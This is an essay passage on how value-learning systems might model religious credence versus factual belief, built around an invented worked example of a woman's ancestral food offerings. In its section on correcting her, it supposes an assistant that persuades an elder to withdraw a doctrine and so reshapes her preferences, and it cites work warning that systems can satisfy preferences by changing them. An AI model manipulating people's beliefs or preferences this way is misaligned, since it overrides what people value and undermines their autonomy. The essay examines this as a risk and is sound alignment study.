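Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental capacity. A learner could then treat a hasty choice as weaker evidence than one made after long deliberation. Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier considered a related assumption, that apparent biases were efficient in our ancestors' environments. They thought it extremely hard to apply, and objected that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

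A theory of attitudes could be another such assumption, since it predicts which ideas will guide someone's behaviour and when. None of this work on value learning draws on Van Leeuwen's theory, so applying it here is an extrapolation.

### Food for an ancestor

Take an invented example. Tala often visits her grandfather's tomb. She leaves food for him on 90% of her visits during rituals and on 10% of her other visits. When someone has only two options, the softmax formula depends on the difference between their expected utilities. Suppose that feeding her grandfather is worth 5 to Tala if he can eat, that leaving food costs her 2.5, and that β is 1. If p is the probability that he can eat, as she sees it, then

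P(offer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(5p − 2.5)))

One fixed value of p gives one rate of offering, so it can't fit both kinds of visit. If she makes the same number of each kind, the best-fitting value is .5, which predicts that she leaves food half the time. The learner would infer that she is undecided about whether the dead can eat and predict her behaviour badly on every visit.

Three other models fit both rates. In the shifting-belief model, p is .061 on ordinary visits and rises to .939 during a ritual. In the bonus model, p is always .061, but during a ritual leaving food is worth an extra 4.39 to her, whether or not anyone eats it. In the credence model, her factual belief also stays at .061, but during a ritual a religious credence with a weight of .939 replaces it in the formula. This weight is how strongly the credence guides her, not how confident she is.

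Each model has two adjustable numbers, so each can fit the two rates exactly, and the fit is no evidence for any of them. To tell the models apart, the learner has to know what Tala would do if something changed. The table gives her chance of leaving food during a ritual.

| Change | Shifting belief | Bonus for the act | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Evidence lowers p to 0 in every setting | 8% | 87% | 90% |
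| A special authority withdraws the doctrine | Depends on whether she trusts the authority as a source of information | 90% | 10% |
| Another meal would do her grandfather no good | 8% | 87% | 8% |

When p is 0, Tala expects no benefit to her grandfather, so only the cost of 2.5 remains in the shifting-belief model. In the bonus model, she still gains 4.39 from the act, so she usually keeps leaving food. In the credence model, the evidence changes her factual belief, but that belief wasn't guiding the offering.

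Suppose instead that a revered elder announces that the dead do not eat after all. If Tala's credence depends on his authority, she loses it and falls back on her factual belief, so she leaves food on only 10% of visits. In the bonus model nothing changes, because the bonus is for the act itself. In the shifting-belief model she may also stop, if she treats the elder as a well-informed witness. His announcement therefore can't distinguish the shifting-belief model from the credence model, although the evidence can.

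A slightly different bonus would give nearly the same predictions as the credence model. If Tala values leaving food because the elder asks people to, the bonus disappears when he withdraws the doctrine, and her rate falls to 10%. After contrary evidence, the two models predict 87% and 90%, and an observer would have to watch many hundreds of rituals to detect that difference.

Suppose, as in the last row of the table, that Tala's brother has just left a large meal, so by the doctrine their grandfather is full. If Tala is guided by the idea that he eats, she has little reason to leave more, but if she is trying to please the elder, she still has a reason. A modeller could keep the bonus by applying it only when the doctrine implies that the grandfather is hungry. But the "desire" would then contain a representation of the grandfather's appetite that guides Tala in ritual and changes when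 the elder says so, which is most of what Van Leeuwen means by a religious credence.

The shifting-belief model can be extended in the same way. If evidence lowers p on ordinary days but never in ritual, the model makes the same predictions as the credence model. Levy's view suggests another version, in which Tala believes all along that her grandfather can eat but seldom thinks of it outside ritual. A reminder on an ordinary visit should then make her leave food, provided it doesn't also make her feel she is in a religious setting.

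These tests can distinguish only between the models on the list. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because their learner is already given how the person would behave after any change. The test with evidence is also hard to run. On ordinary visits, lowering p from .061 to 0 would reduce Tala's offerings only from 10% to 8%, so her behaviour would hardly show whether the evidence had convinced her.

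### Taking her word for it

Alternatively, a learner could ask Tala what she thinks. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) connects statements about beliefs to the kind of model that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used, by inferring which goals, beliefs and plans would together explain someone's actions. A learner could also do the reverse, using what Tala says to narrow down the explanations of what she does.

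A system that infers human values must at least register when a person has stated a belief. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), by Suzgun and colleagues, reports that language models such as GPT-4 often failed to register this when a belief stated in the first person contradicted what they had learned in training. If Tala writes, "I believe my grandfather eats the food I leave", and then asks whether she believes this, a model that makes this error might answer that the dead cannot eat instead of confirming that she believes it.

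GPT-4 is now an old model, but *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) describes the same kind of failure, in which a model is asked whether the user believes a claim and instead checks whether the claim is true. It used 18 verbs, not just the earlier test's "believe", and also compared instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking.

The error is like assuming that the student always knew where the food trucks were. In both cases the system replaces the person's view of the facts with the facts themselves. A system would have to correct this error to understand Tala, but it could report her beliefs perfectly and still treat them all as one kind.

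Her choice between "think" and "believe" may be another clue, though the evidence comes from people's guesses about invented characters. Asking her directly about the ancestors runs into the refrigerator-light problem, so the learner would do better to ask about something practical, such as whether she minds if a neighbour's dog eats the food overnight.

### What it would mean to correct her

Suppose a household assistant has to decide whether to order food for the next ritual, and that Tala's grandfather cannot in fact eat. In the shifting-belief model, leaving food is worth −2.5 to her, since she bears the cost and he gets nothing. In the bonus model it is worth about +1.9, because she gains 4.39 from the act. In the credence model it is worth −2.5 if judged by the facts, or about +2.2 if judged by her credence. The same record of visits can therefore support either ordering the food or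 advising her against it.

If Tala has made a factual mistake, correcting it helps reveal what she wants. Someone walking to a noodle shop would usually be glad to hear that it is closed, and where she goes next shows what else she likes. In the shifting-belief model, Tala wants her grandfather to be fed. If she learns that food can't reach him, she may stop leaving it and look for another way to honour him.

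In the credence model, an assistant that tried to "correct" Tala would find that evidence did not change her offerings. It might then discover that the elder's word does, and persuade him to withdraw the doctrine. Her offerings would fall to 10%, and the assistant might infer that she had never really wanted to make them. But according to Van Leeuwen, people see acting on their credences as virtuous and treat those credences as part of who they are, so Tala may have lost something she valued.

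We can't infer this loss from how often Tala makes offerings. The credence model describes what guides her, but not whether she is glad to have the credence. She might be relieved to stop spending money on food that nobody eats. The assistant would need other evidence to find out, such as whether she teaches the practice to her children or misses it after she stops.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's formal account, a system overrides someone's desires when it puts her in a situation where she acts badly by the standard of those desires. They use this idea to distinguish informative advertisements from manipulative ones. But to apply it to Tala, we have to know what she wants. If she only wants her grandfather to be fed, then she loses nothing when she stops leaving food. If she values the offering itself, the assistant has led her to give up something good.

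*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a related worry, that people partly form their preferences while dealing with an AI system. A system that aims only to satisfy the preferences people express can succeed by changing those preferences. An assistant that talked the elder out of his doctrine could then point to Tala's satisfaction with a cheaper ritual.

Leaving every credence alone would also be unsafe. The parents who prayed over their feverish daughter may have regarded their doctrine as sacred, but she still needed a doctor. A learner that mistakes a credence for a factual error may take away something a person values, while the opposite mistake may leave someone in danger.

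### Does it need more than one kind of belief?

The food-truck experiments suggest the main argument for representing religious credence separately from factual belief. When the model could not represent the student's false beliefs, it also misjudged his desires. If people have religious credences and a system cannot represent them, it will have to attribute their effects to something else. In Tala's case, it might infer that she wants to leave food for its own sake, and then wrongly predict that she will leave another meal after her brother has fed their grandfather.

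A separate attitude type could also help the learner generalise, if the properties of that attitude tend to occur together. Suppose the learner has found that Tala's idea that her grandfather eats guides her mainly in ritual, resists evidence and depends on the elder. It can then predict that another idea that depends on the elder, such as that the dead dislike loud music, will also guide her mainly in ritual and resist evidence. A learner that gave each ritual act its own bonus would have to learn each bonus separately.

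There are also good reasons to look first to Tala's desires for an explanation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a bare ranking of options leaves out. They propose a model in which a person evaluates her options by several standards, weighs them against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Tala might judge an offering by whether it shows respect, whether it keeps the family together and whether it wastes food. During a ritual, with her relatives around her, respect and family count for more. So she leaves food on most ritual visits and few others, and throughout she has an ordinary belief that her grandfather can't eat it.

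Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that the usual way of representing desires, as a sum of rewards for what happens at each moment, can't easily express a wish to keep a promise. If Tala promised her grandmother that she would leave food at every ritual, a learner that couldn't represent the promise would have trouble explaining her behaviour. It might then attribute a religious credence to her to make up for what its account of her desires leaves out.

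Extra attitude types also give the learner more ways to make mistakes. If a man insists that his drinking does him no harm, a learner that represents only factual beliefs will treat this as an error, but one that also represents credences could classify it as a sacred commitment and stop warning him about the harm. Almost any stubborn opinion could be a credence, so the learner would need strict conditions for using the category. For example, it should require that the idea stop influencing the person outside a setting the designers specified in advance.

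Designers can't easily check such a classification. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) notes that a person's true beliefs are often unavailable to compare with what a system infers. Her attitudes are no easier to observe. Designers could still test predictions about behaviour, for instance by fitting each model to Tala's past visits and seeing which best predicts what she does after her brother leaves the large meal.

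A system that infers human values needs to represent that an idea can guide a person in one setting and not another, and that a priest's word may change it when evidence doesn't. But the system could record these things separately for each idea, so it doesn't have to sort ideas into factual beliefs and credences. If Van Leeuwen is right about human psychology, the records would fall into clusters that the system could discover. On Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, the records would fully describe what the person believes, whether or not they formed clusters.

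Even with a complete set of records, the assistant would not know whether to order Tala's food. It could ask her on an ordinary day, when she has time to think and is aware that her grandfather will not eat. If she says yes, that is good evidence that she values the offering for some reason other than feeding him. If she says no, but would have said yes at the tomb, the assistant has to decide which answer should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give more weight to the answer she had thought about longer, but Tala may have thought about her grandfather longest during the rituals.
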